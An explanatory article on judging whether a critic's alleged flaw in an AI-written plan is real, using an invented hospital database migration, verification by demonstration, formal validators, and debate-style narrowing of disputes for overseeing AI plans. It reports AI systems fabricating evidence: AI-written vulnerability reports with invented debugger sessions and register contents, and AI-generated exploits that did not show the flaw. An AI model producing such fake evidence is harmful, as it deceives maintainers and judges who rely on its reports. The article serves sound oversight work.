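# Deciding whether an alleged flaw in an AI's plan is real

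## What has to be decided when a critic alleges a flaw

AI systems can write plans, such as ordered steps for moving a company's data, running an experiment or changing a piece of software, which people or other AI systems then carry out. A plan can be wrong in ways its reader won't notice, so one safeguard is to have a second party, often another AI system, look for flaws before anyone acts. Somebody then has to decide whether an alleged flaw is real, and that person may lack the expertise or time to check.

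The problem has four roles. The *planner* is the AI system that wrote the plan. The *critic* is the person or AI system that alleges a flaw in it. The *judge* must accept or reject the allegation, and may know less than both the planner and the critic. An *adjudicator* is an expert, a panel or an AI system that the judge can ask to decide instead.

Critics err in both directions, so the judge cannot simply believe them. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for open mathematical problems in which the critic rejected one solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. On another problem, a critic accepted a solution that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical assertion that the cited references did not prove.

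The judge also cannot safely do without a critic. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people working on programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects in the agent's output, and some misread evidence of a defect in front of them. The judge's habits also mattered when the judge was an AI system. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and where the judge treated the critic's words as a claim to verify instead of testimony to summarise. They tested code and logic puzzles, and offer the extension to long-horizon planning as a hypothesis.

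### An invented plan and three allegations

Suppose a hospital wants to move its pharmacy's records to a new database over a weekend, and an AI system writes the plan. At midnight on Friday a program copies the old records and converts them to the new format, while the wards keep entering orders. On Saturday the wards switch over. If something goes badly wrong, a rollback script restores the old database. The plan also introduces a double-check, in which a second member of staff must confirm each high-risk dose. The judge is the head pharmacist, who knows medicines well but cannot read the scripts. A critic, another AI system, makes three claims.

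- Claim A: the rollback script loses orders entered after midnight.
- Claim B: one class of records, the liquid medicines, will have its dose units misread, so that a number of milligrams turns into the same number of millilitres.
- Claim C: night staff will bypass the new double-check within weeks.

The example is invented, but the worries in it are common. *Electronic Health Record Transitions* (Bates and Ratwani, 2023) reports that hospitals typically switch record systems on a Saturday, because it is a slow day, and that at several institutions hundreds or more radiography orders got "lost" when interfaces between systems failed. Bates and Ratwani count medications among the hardest data to transfer, because the coding of how and when to take a drug is less well specified than other parts of the record.

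### Existence, relevance and severity

A *flaw claim* is a statement that a named part of a plan will fail or cause harm under stated conditions. Claim A qualifies because it names the script and the condition (a rollback, with orders entered after midnight), whereas "The migration is risky" names neither a part nor a condition. Engineers have had to require the same specificity in challenges to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a drone or a medical device is safe enough to use. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers on how engineers document these challenges and concludes that each one needs a rationale, its underlying assumptions, the affected component and the operating conditions in which it applies. People need the scope to falsify a challenge and the rationale to evaluate or rebut it properly.

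Even for a well-formed claim, a judge should consider three questions separately: whether the defect exists (existence), whether it would matter for the plan's purpose (relevance), and how bad it would be (severity). The judge can uphold the claim only if the defect both exists and is relevant. A *spurious claim* is either false, or true but makes no difference to whether the plan works.

A flaw can exist without being relevant more often than one might expect, and software security has a standard way to record the difference. Under CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, a supplier states whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. A supplier who answers "not affected" can give one of five reasons. Two are that the flaw is absent, because the product doesn't contain the component or contains it without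 the vulnerable code. The other three are that the vulnerable code is present but doesn't matter, because the product never runs it, an attacker cannot control it, or built-in protections block the attack. For example, Heartbleed, a notorious vulnerability in the OpenSSL encryption library, didn't affect applications that used the library only to generate random numbers, because they never called the faulty function.

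Claim A could also describe a real defect that does little harm to the plan. Perhaps the script drops every order entered after midnight, but the wards also keep a paper log all weekend, and the plan tells staff to re-enter orders from it after any rollback. If someone later deletes the log from the plan to save effort, claim A becomes relevant again, so a judge who rejects a claim as irrelevant ought to write down what the rejection depends on. CISA gives a similar caution about its own categories, warning that an attacker may be able to divert a program onto a path that its supplier thought it would never take.

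A critic can also be wrong about the defect it names while the plan has a different defect close by. Suppose the conversion program reads milligrams correctly but drops decimal points. Claim B is then false as stated, and a judge who is scoring critics can fairly reject it. But the hospital needs to know whether the plan has any flaw, and a head pharmacist who files the claim under "rejected" and moves on loses the best available clue to the dropped decimal points.

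Severity is kept separate from whether a flaw is real because a judge can be certain that a minor flaw is real and quite unsure about a serious one. If a liquid contains 10 milligrams per millilitre, a 50-milligram dose is 5 millilitres. The misreading in claim B would make it 50 millilitres, a tenfold overdose, and staff might not catch it. Bates and Ratwani describe an institution that accidentally set the default dose of an important opioid too high, and note that clinicians typically assume a suggested dose is appropriate. How to rate severity on a scale is a separate problem.

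### Witnesses and verdicts

A judge who cannot follow a whole plan may still be able to check one piece of it. A *witness* is a piece of evidence that shows a flaw and that someone can check without understanding the whole plan, such as a failing test or a counterexample. The idea comes from Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, who needed a way to grade mathematical answers too hard for people to verify in full. They write the judge's task as

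$$\text{Check}_V(w;\, q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld}, \text{rejected}, \text{unresolved}\}$$

where $V$ is the verifier, $w$ the witness, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $B$ a fixed budget for checking. For a plan, $q$ becomes the purpose that the plan has to serve, $a$ the plan itself, and $B$ the hours, money or computing time that the judge can spend before the weekend.

Claim A can be demonstrated clearly. Someone enters a test order at five past midnight in a copy of the system, runs the rollback script and looks for the order. The head pharmacist can see that it is gone without reading any code. The missing order shows that the flaw exists, but whether the flaw is relevant still depends on the paper log. For claim B, showing a single liquid-medicine record before and after conversion would be enough.

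Marro and colleagues require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. A witness that a sound verifier upholds therefore proves that the flaw exists. If nobody produces a witness, however, the judge learns only that these critics found none in this search, within this budget.

Programmers have long known about this asymmetry. Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has $2^{54}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years.

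A thorough search can also look in the wrong place. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (VA OIG, 2024), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes a case close to claim B. A coding error attached wrong medication identifiers to prescriptions as they passed from hospitals on a new record system to a shared repository. Hospitals still on the old system relied on that repository for automatic checks on allergies and drug interactions. The vendor had tested the interfaces, but the testing plan focused on whether data reached the repository, and nobody verified that the data were accurate when hospitals on the old system read them. The problems went undetected for more than two years. Together with related transmission errors, they put about 250,000 patients at risk.

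Soundness is an assumption, and real verifiers only approach it. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a mathematically trained author reviewed 101 counterexamples that an automatic verifier had accepted and judged 2 of them invalid. One of the two satisfied the theorem's remaining hypotheses but did not contradict its conclusion. "Upheld" therefore means that a particular check gave a particular result, which is very strong evidence in a case like this one but does not guarantee that the flaw is real.

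Judges need the option of calling an alleged flaw *unresolved*. Without it, a judge who runs out of time has to declare the flaw real or not real before settling the question. Careful procedures therefore allow a third verdict. In *Maestro* (2026), a system in which AI agents develop machine-checked proofs, the judge of alleged counterexamples must return "inconclusive" unless it can certify the falsification or show that the counterexample is invalid. CISA's scheme includes the status "under investigation". An unresolved claim still leaves the hospital to decide what to do on Friday. Postponing is cautious but expensive, and Bates and Ratwani advise hospitals to do everything they can to avoid it, partly because of the temporary staff already hired and the penalties that some vendors charge. When a claim is unresolved, the decision depends largely on how severe the alleged flaw would be.

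### Why a plan is harder to judge than code or a proof

Some plans can be checked as rigorously as proofs. Researchers in automated planning write the rules of a small world in a formal language, stating what must be true before each action and what the action changes. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains that a program called VAL then steps through a proposed plan, checking that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state meets the goal. If the plan is invalid, VAL reports the first action whose preconditions fail, which automatically provides a witness to the flaw. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a block-stacking robot that executes only plans approved by such a validator, so it never runs an invalid plan, however often the language model proposes one.

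Nobody has written a hospital's rules in that form. The pharmacy plan has a purpose ("move the records safely"), some explicit constraints and many unstated expectations. A critic can show that the plan breaks an explicit constraint, but where the constraint is missing, the critic and planner may end up arguing over what the hospital wanted, which a witness can't settle. Formalising part of the plan helps only with that part. According to the same work on language-model fallibility, a filter that blocks bad actions during execution blocks only the violations its model can predict.

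Claims A and B concern what a program does with given inputs, which someone can check this week. Claim C is a forecast about how tired people will behave in November, and the best available evidence for it comes from other places. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite observational studies in which nurses performed required double-checks for between roughly half and almost all of the doses they gave. Their reasons for skipping checks included time pressure and the lack of a second nurse, both of which seem likely on a night shift. This evidence makes claim C plausible but doesn't show that it is true of this hospital. The claim is also vague, because the critic never said how many skipped checks amount to a bypass.

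Its relevance is also unclear. Zhao and colleagues report insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors compared with a single check. If the double-check prevents few errors, losing it does little harm. But if the planner was counting on it to catch misread doses, claim C matters much more when claim B is true. A judge who considers the claims one at a time may miss that flaws in a plan can depend on one another in this way.

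The most direct way to settle a forecast is to carry out the plan and watch, which can reveal flaws that readers miss. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviews of AI-written and human-written research ideas before and after researchers carried them out. Reviewers of the finished projects found weaknesses that reviewers of the bare ideas had overlooked, such as metrics that did not match those of earlier work. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the AI-written ideas, but only from 4.83 to 4.78 for the human ones. (The human lead after execution was not statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point.) A failed research project wastes some months, but actions by AI agents can have seriously harmful or irreversible consequences, as *AI Agents Push Humans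 Out of the Loop* (2026) stresses. A tenfold overdose, for example, can't be undone. The judge therefore often can't carry out the plan to check for the flaws that matter most.

### When most allegations are wrong

So far the judge has faced three claims. An AI critic can easily produce hundreds, and the judge's error rate on a single claim is then a poor guide to how far to trust its verdicts. Suppose critics raise 1,000 claims, of which 50 are real, and a fairly good judge upholds 90% of the real claims and 10% of the spurious ones. For simplicity, assume the judge leaves none unresolved.

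| | Real | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Rejected | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 upheld claims, 45 are real, or 32%. This share is the *precision* of the judge's upheld verdicts. The precision of the critics, meaning the share of the claims they raised that are real, is 5%, which is also the *base rate* that the judge starts from. So the judge has improved the odds greatly, and two out of three upheld claims are still spurious. In general, with base rate $p$, an uphold rate of $s$ on real claims and of $f$ on spurious ones,

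$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is small, precision depends almost entirely on $f$. A judge who caught every real flaw but still upheld 10% of the spurious claims would raise precision only from 32% to 34%. Halving $f$ to 5% instead would raise it to 49%, as would critics withholding half of their spurious claims. If half of all claims were real, the original judge's precision would be 90%.

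The 140 upheld claims could go to a second judge with the same error rates. If the two judges made their mistakes independently, the second would uphold about 50 of the claims, roughly 81% of them real, and would wrongly reject four or five more real flaws. But an argument that misled the first judge may well mislead the second.

Only 5 of the 860 rejected claims are real, about 0.6%, so rejections are wrong far less often. But the table gives every claim equal weight, however serious the alleged flaw, and one of those five could be claim B.

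## Confirming a flaw by making it happen

The surest way to show that part of a plan will fail is to make it fail somewhere harmless. A *demonstration* either does this or shows a case in which the failure must happen. Demonstrations are useful when the judge knows less than the critic, because seeing a failure takes less expertise than explaining it.

The critic usually proposes the test set-up, and a badly chosen one can produce a failure that the plan never would. Careful judges therefore have the critic supply exact inputs and conditions, and have someone with no stake in the verdict run them on a copy of the system that neither the planner nor the critic has altered. Everyone agrees before the run what result will count as the failure. Afterwards, someone compares the set-up with the conditions that the plan assumes.

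### Rerunning claims A and B

Claim A is that the rollback script loses orders entered after midnight. Before anyone can test this, the critic has to specify the version of the script, when the orders are entered and when the rollback starts. Someone on the hospital's IT staff who had no part in the plan then copies the old and new databases to an isolated machine, sets its clock to Friday night and enters three orders for an invented patient. The first is entered at 23:55, before the planned copying begins, the second at 00:05, while the wards still use the old system, and the third on Saturday afternoon, after they have switched to the new one. The tester confirms that all three orders appear on screen, runs the script and checks for them again.

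If claim A is true, the 23:55 order, which serves as a control, survives and the later two vanish. If the control vanishes too, either the script is worse than the critic alleged or the tester set up the copy wrongly, and claim A stays open until someone finds out which. If only the Saturday order vanishes, the script keeps late orders that went into the old database and loses those that went into the new one. That flaw is real but narrower than the one the critic described. The head pharmacist should record the narrower version, because whoever repairs the script will work from that record.

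Next the tester compares the run with the plan. For example, the plan may tell staff to export recent orders before starting a rollback, while the critic's instructions left that step out. In that case the orders vanished because the tester skipped the export, and the tester has to repeat the run with it included.

Claim B, that the conversion program misreads the dose units of liquid medicines, takes even less to test. The critic names a stored record, such as the earlier dose of 50 milligrams, or 5 millilitres. The tester runs the program on that record and, as a control, on a record for a tablet. For the liquid, either amount is a correct output, while 50 millilitres confirms the misreading. The tester should read the result on the screen a nurse would use, a kind of check nobody made in the Veterans Affairs case.

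One record shows that the misreading can happen, but claim B is about a whole class of records. The tester can easily convert every liquid medicine in a copy of the database and count how many change their units. If only the critic's record does, the more likely fault is that this one record was entered badly.

A run in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. If all three orders survive the rollback, Claim A may be false, or the script may lose an order only when a ward saves it during the few seconds it takes to copy a particular table. One run on an isolated machine would probably miss that. If the critic stated exact conditions and repeated runs under those conditions produce no failure, the judge can reject the claim as stated, but a handful of clean runs can't settle a claim that the fault is intermittent.

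### Proof of concept in software security

Security researchers call a program or sequence of steps that triggers a vulnerability a *proof of concept*. GitHub, the code-hosting company, pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its platform. It had seen a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact, some with no proof of concept at all. In May 2026 it announced that a complete report must include a working proof of concept and show what an attacker could actually achieve, so the researcher has to establish both that the flaw exists and that it matters. A report that a bug "could lead to" some harm, without a demonstration that it does, counts as incomplete. GitHub welcomes findings made with AI tools as long as the researcher has reproduced them first.

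The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, applied the same idea to critics that were themselves AI systems. In its final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. AIxCC's *Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025) required a system that claimed a vulnerability to submit the exact input that triggered it, along with the build settings and the name of the *harness*, a small program that feeds inputs to the software under test. The organisers then ran the input. A crash they could reliably reproduce earned up to 2 points, while a submission they could not reproduce earned nothing and lowered the team's accuracy rating. A reproducible crash caused only by a fault in the harness also earned nothing, but it didn't lower the accuracy rating.

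A working repair earned up to 6 points, and a correct verdict on a report that came without a proof earned up to 1. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a study of the competition, that the weights reflect how much developer time each submission saves, since a proof shows only that a problem exists and a repair solves it. The proofs were also used to test repairs, because a patch counted only if it stopped every crash that any team or the organisers had produced for that vulnerability. The hospital can test the repair for claim A in the same way. Once the planner has corrected the rollback script, the tester enters the old test orders again, along with several new ones at other times, so that a script fixed only for 00:05 will not pass.

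DARPA reports that the systems together found 54 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones that nobody had planted. Rerunning the proofs was still worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues found that most systems' proofs were more than 80% accurate, but the third-place system managed only 61.8%, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability after its central scheduler crashed, so a judge who counted proofs instead of distinct flaws would have greatly overestimated how many it had found.

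In the competition, systems also suspected some flaws that they could not trigger. Three teams' systems wrote repairs for some of these anyway, since a vulnerability can be obvious to someone reading the code but hard to trigger. They limited how many of these repairs they submitted and delayed submitting them, in one case until 30 minutes before the deadline. When the organisers sent round unproven reports for assessment, the two highest-placed systems endorsed a report only if it matched a crash they had already produced, and otherwise submitted no verdict.

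A crash is an unusually convenient sign of a flaw, because software is hardly ever meant to crash. But the organisers still had to leave five software projects out of the scoring because those projects had no test harness. Much of a hospital's plan has no equivalent of a harness either. Before a tester can show that a handover between shifts fails, somebody has to decide what counts as a failed handover.

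### Tools that try the bug before reporting it

Current AI tools for code security try to reproduce flaws as part of the search. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* on Codex Security, its tool for finding vulnerabilities, a model first ranks likely issues, and the system then tries to reproduce each one in a clean, isolated computing environment (a container) that it discards afterwards. The system labels the issues it reproduces "validated". It labels the rest "unvalidated", meaning unresolved, and keeps a log of what it tried so that an engineer can adjust the steps and try again.

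Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, says Anthropic's model Mythos Preview tries to prove a suspected bug is real by writing code that should trigger it, compiling the code in a scratch environment and running it. If the expected failure doesn't occur, the model reads the output, revises its hypothesis and tries again. In an example from Anthropic, Claude found an old security fix in the history of GhostScript, a program that processes documents. It then looked for other places that called the same function without the fix, and built a file that crashed the program when opened.

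A model that keeps revising until something breaks may end up with a real crash that the alleged flaw didn't cause, which is one reason to have somebody else repeat the run. Anthropic passes its models' findings to outside security firms, which reproduce each one before anybody tells the software's maintainers. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which one model searches for bugs and a different model checks them. It also recommends a validator that cannot file findings of its own.

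The neutral party also needs protection, because a critic's instructions may be hostile. Elastic Security Labs' *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes a system that assesses vulnerability reports sent to the software company Elastic. The system reads a report on one virtual machine and reproduces the alleged fault on another, which has no access to the wider collection of reports and shuts itself down after 30 minutes. A hospital that runs a critic's test script should likewise keep the script away from live records and the hospital network.

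### Evidence that nobody ran

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. His October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), debunk an AI-written report that seemed to contain a complete demonstration of a flaw. The report blamed a function that doesn't exist and showed a crash that doesn't happen. It also included an invented session in a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its internal state, and invented contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash.

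Register contents look persuasive because they would be tedious for a person to fake, but a language model can write them as easily as anything else. So a transcript, log or screenshot from the critic is only the critic's word that a demonstration took place. If claim A came with a screenshot showing a database and a missing order, the head pharmacist could not tell whether the screenshot was real. But the pharmacist can ask the IT department whether the named script exists, and then have somebody run it.

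Wholly invented reports have become less of a problem for curl. Stenberg says the share of worthless reports has stayed low in 2026, and that the new AI tools are good at building working reproductions. He now complains that the tools find bugs very well but understand security context poorly, so many technically correct reports describe something that isn't a vulnerability. A judge who receives a working demonstration therefore still has to check whether it shows a real flaw.

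### A demonstration of a different fault

In December 2025 many people published demonstrations that did not show the flaw they were meant to show. On 3 December the maintainers of React, a widely used library for building websites, disclosed a critical vulnerability, nicknamed React2Shell, in the part of React that runs on servers. Supposed exploits spread within hours. Davidson (2025), who had discovered the flaw, warned the next day in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many of them were not genuine. They worked only if a site's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, such as one that executes system commands, which would be dangerous even on a server without the React flaw. According to the security company Miggo, many early exploits ran only because their creators had replaced parts of the server with imitations and never tested a real application.

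The first genuine public exploit appeared on the afternoon of 4 December. Staff at the security company VulnCheck reviewed the published exploits by hand, and by noon on 10 December they had approved 128 and blocked 127 (Baines, 2025, *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*). The first wave consisted almost entirely of useless AI-generated code.

React2Shell was real and severe throughout, so anyone who debunked a bogus exploit and concluded that the alarm was false would have made a serious mistake. Davidson worried about a related error, in which an administrator tries a bogus exploit on a vulnerable server, sees nothing happen and decides that the server is safe. A judge who finds a demonstration invalid learns something about the critic but almost nothing about whether the plan is flawed.

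A tester can catch a mismatch by removing the alleged cause and running the test again. If an exploit still works on a server with the repaired version of React, it must rely on something else. In the hospital, the tester can take the liquid-medicine record from claim B and convert it with a version of the program in which the unit is fixed by hand. If the dose still comes out as 50, in the wrong units, something after the conversion is changing it, perhaps the screen that displays it. Repairing the conversion would then leave the hospital with a dangerous flaw.

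### A true failure under excluded conditions

Some demonstrations work every time and still don't show a flaw in the system. A researcher can put malicious code in a GitHub repository, copy the repository to a computer and show the code running there. GitHub treats this as the user's responsibility, because copying a repository means choosing to trust it. A researcher would show a flaw in the platform by getting past one of GitHub's security controls without needing the victim to trust malicious content.

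Elastic Security Labs makes a similar distinction for attacks that make a service unavailable. It counts a single crafted request that exhausts a server's memory as a valid bug, but treats sending thousands of requests at once until the server fails as out of scope, even though this works. Roughly 40% of the reports in this category describe the second kind of attack. Several of Elastic's features also fetch data from web addresses by design, so demonstrating that they do this reveals a flaw only if the request bypasses a restriction or comes from a user who should not be able to make it. The triage system checks who the realistic attacker is, what access that person already has and whether the alleged flaw adds anything to it.

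Conditions outside the tested component can matter just as much. Davidson noted that some hosting providers had added runtime protections, so scanners could correctly find the vulnerable version of React on a server where, as far as Davidson knew, the attack would fail.

In the hospital example, suppose the critic demonstrates claim B with a record whose unit field is blank, and the conversion program fills the blank with "millilitres". The planner replies that the old system never lets anyone save a blank unit. The head pharmacist can have someone check this by searching the old database for blank units. If there are none, the failure is real but irrelevant to the plan. If a dozen turn up, left over from an earlier import, the plan's assumption is false and the claim stands.

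The planner should also have stated the assumption before the test. Otherwise, the planner could dismiss any demonstration of a flaw by excluding its conditions afterwards. This is a good reason to publish the list of exclusions in advance, as GitHub does.

### Rehearsing the whole plan

A dry run on copied data can reveal problems that testing one script would miss, such as a step that takes nine hours instead of five or a technician without the right password. Staff carry out every step of the weekend's work in order, at the planned times, on a copy of the system. They should use the full set of records, since a sample may omit the rare ones and will understate how long the copying takes. But even with a full copy, laboratory systems aren't sending it results and wards aren't entering orders at their usual rate.

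In a pilot, one ward uses the new system for real patients while the others wait, which tests the connections and the staff as well as the software. But patients can be harmed, and a ward that volunteers may be better organised than the rest. The hospital would not want to discover that claim B is true this way. It should run a pilot only after cheaper tests have dealt with the failures that could injure someone.

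Simulation can explore cases that are too dangerous or too slow to try. A hospital could model a whole winter of orders and see whether the new database keeps up. But the results depend on what the modeller put in. If the model assumes that the new interface sends every order correctly, no number of runs will reveal whether the interface loses orders.

The AI Cyber Challenge's rehearsals were useful, but they didn't prevent failures that depended on the size of the real task. Zhang and colleagues report that the semifinal exposed two flaws in the competition's design, which the organisers corrected. One was a rule that disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing vulnerabilities but poor at finding them. Before the scored final, the organisers also held three unscored rounds on separate challenges that mirrored the real setting. Three of the seven systems still had severe stability problems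 in the final. For two of them, the most likely trigger was a single project whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Stability accounted for most of the gap in the final scores, in which the winner had nearly 80% more points than the runner-up.

### Replaying a formally written plan

A validator such as VAL can find certain flaws in a formally written plan by simulating its actions one by one, without carrying them out. Suppose the hospital formalises a small part of the migration. At the start the old database is online, and the goal is to have a verified copy and the old database switched off.

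| Step | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the records | Old database online | Copy exists |
| 2. Switch off the old database | Copy exists | Old database offline |
| 3. Compare the copy with the original | Copy exists, old database online | Copy verified |

Step 1 can run because the old database is online, and step 2 can run because step 1 created the copy. At step 3 the validator stops and reports that the old database must be online but is not. The head pharmacist can confirm this from the table in a few seconds. If steps 2 and 3 are swapped, every precondition holds, the final state meets the goal, and the validator accepts the plan.

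The validator accepts the plan even if claim A is true, because no row of the table mentions orders entered after midnight. With an added rule that a rollback requires an export of recent orders, it would reject any plan that rolled back without one, but anyone who thinks of adding that rule has already noticed the flaw. The validator is useful mainly for catching violations of known rules in plans too long for people to trace reliably.

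Researchers have tried using a language model as the validator. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on several problems with exact answers. One was Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. Another, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same logic but misleading names, so an action might be called "succumb" and require a condition called "pain". The names do not affect VAL, which supplied the correct verdicts. But GPT-4 rejected 100 of the 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld and often misstated whether an action's preconditions held.

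GPT-4 also rejected 395 of the 397 invalid plans, which gave it an overall accuracy of about 80%. But 79% of all the plans in the test were invalid, and among the 495 that GPT-4 rejected, the share was only slightly higher, at 80%. A judge who heard that GPT-4 had found a flaw in a plan would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the plan was invalid.

The errors mattered when GPT-4 used its own criticism to improve its plans. In Mystery Blocksworld, its success rate fell from 4% on the first attempt to zero after rounds of self-criticism. In ordinary Blocksworld, self-criticism raised the rate from 40% to 55%. The rate reached 60% when VAL checked the plans instead and reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when VAL also identified the first error. Identifying the error made little difference in the other problems. When GPT-4 simply guessed 25 times and VAL picked out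 any correct plan, the success rate in Blocksworld was 72%.

These error rates are out of date, since today's models are far more capable. A validator is still worth using where one exists, because a capable model can run VAL itself and give the judge the exact step and precondition that failed, which the judge can check without trusting the model.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof checker verify every step. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier finished doing this for the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The team used a proof checker called Coq, and the work took about six years.

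A published proof can contain an error even though its theorem is true. Someone judging a plan faces the same situation when a critic refutes one of the planner's reasons for a step that works anyway.

When a proof checker rejects a step, the step may be false, or it may be true with some of the reasoning left out. To confirm that it is false, the critic has to formally prove the opposite, often by giving a counterexample. Once the checker accepts that proof, the formal step has been shown to be false, and a judge who understands none of the mathematics can rely on the result.

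What the checker cannot establish is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so that 2 − 3 equals 0. Consider the statement that taking $b$ from $a$ and then adding $b$ back always returns $a$:

$$(a - b) + b = a$$

This is true in ordinary arithmetic but false when written in Lean for natural numbers, because with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ the left side equals 3. A critic could produce a valid machine-checked refutation, and the mathematician who had ordinary subtraction in mind would still be right. Only somebody who understands both the informal claim and the formal one can spot the difference. Comparing the two claims is usually much less work than checking the proof, since it involves only a statement and its definitions, but the proof checker can't do it.

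Mistranslation can also make a bad plan look safe. Suppose the planner offers a machine-checked proof that the rollback script "preserves all orders", but the formal definition of "all orders" covers only those in the database at midnight. The proof is valid, but every order entered at 00:05 still disappears. A critic can give the head pharmacist a better reason to doubt the plan by pointing to that line of the definition than by criticizing the proof.

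### What nobody can run before the weekend

There isn't enough time before the switch to test Claim C, that night staff will bypass the new double-check within weeks. A pilot on one ward would come closest, but it would have to run for weeks to show whether the habit forms, and nurses who know they are being monitored may skip fewer checks than they will later. A simulation would only reproduce the rate of skipped checks that the modeller assumed.

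The critic can still demonstrate things close to claim C. It might show that the software accepts both confirmations from the same login, which would prove that a nurse can bypass the check, but not that nurses will. The critic might also find nights on the November rota when a ward has only one qualified nurse. Nobody can perform the double-check there on those nights, so the rota proves a flaw without any prediction of how nurses will behave, and the head pharmacist can uphold the objection at once.

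On the remaining nights a second nurse is on duty, but tired staff may not interrupt a colleague for every high-risk dose. The hospital could count skipped checks from the first night and decide now how many would make it change the procedure. That would limit the damage if claim C proved true, but the count begins only after the plan starts, so until then the head pharmacist has to judge the claim by the arguments for and against it.

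## Confirming a flaw by argument

A judge who has only arguments to go on may be unable to follow the whole dispute, but can still settle it if each reply has to contest something more specific than the last. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A critic alleges that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI system that wrote the code traces the function on that input, and the critic objects to a line of the trace that calls a library. The system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one installed. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

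### Halving a dispute

This kind of narrowing is most reliable when the two sides disagree about a computation. Suppose the rollback script in claim A rebuilds the pharmacy database by replaying a log of 1,024 entries, one at a time. The planner and the critic each run the script on their own copy of the same midnight backup. The planner then reports that every order is present, but the critic reports that one is missing.

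To avoid checking all 1,024 entries, the judge asks both sides what the database contained after entry 512. If their answers match, the disagreement arises later, and if they differ, it has already arisen. Either way, the judge rules out half of the entries and asks about the middle of those that remain.

| Question | Contents after entry | Answers | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | match | 513–1,024 |
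| 2 | 768 | differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | match | 705–768 |
| 5 | 736 | differ | 705–736 |
| 6 | 720 | differ | 705–720 |
| 7 | 712 | match | 713–720 |
| 8 | 716 | match | 717–720 |
| 9 | 718 | differ | 717–718 |
| 10 | 717 | match | 718 |

Ten questions are enough because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a process with a million steps would need 20. The two sides now agree on the database's contents after entry 717 but disagree about them after entry 718. Someone from the IT department applies entry 718 to the agreed contents, and the head pharmacist sees whose answer was right.

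Computer scientists call this *refereed delegation of computation*. The 2013 paper of that name, by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, showed that a client with little computing power can give a task to several servers and be sure of getting the right answer as long as even one server is honest. To compare their data, the servers can each send a *hash*, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if the data change, instead of the data itself. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) describes how to search for the point of disagreement in a blockchain, where the hashes form a tree with a single hash at its root. The judge starts from two roots that differ, asks both sides for the hashes one level down, and follows the first mismatch, repeating this until it reaches a single entry.

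Halving shows which side misreported a step, but that doesn't always settle whether the flaw is real. A critic who is right about the missing order could still lose the dispute by carelessly misreporting the database after entry 300. The guarantee also fails if both sides are wrong. If the planner and the critic are copies of one model and misread the log in the same way, their answers will match and the search will miss the error.

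### Halving claims A and C

Halving requires that both sides accept a rule for each step, that the steps give the same result every time, and that both sides can state every intermediate result. Claim A can meet these requirements. The rule is the script and the database software that runs it. The steps are repeatable if the tester fixes the clock and keeps other users out. Either side can export the database after any entry.

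*Verde* (2025) applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. Honest parties using different hardware may get slightly different numbers, so *Verde* relies on special versions of common operations that give identical results, down to the last bit, on different machines. The judge can then narrow a dispute to one training step, and within that step to a single mathematical operation. The method at least doubles the computation required, because two parties have to do the same work.

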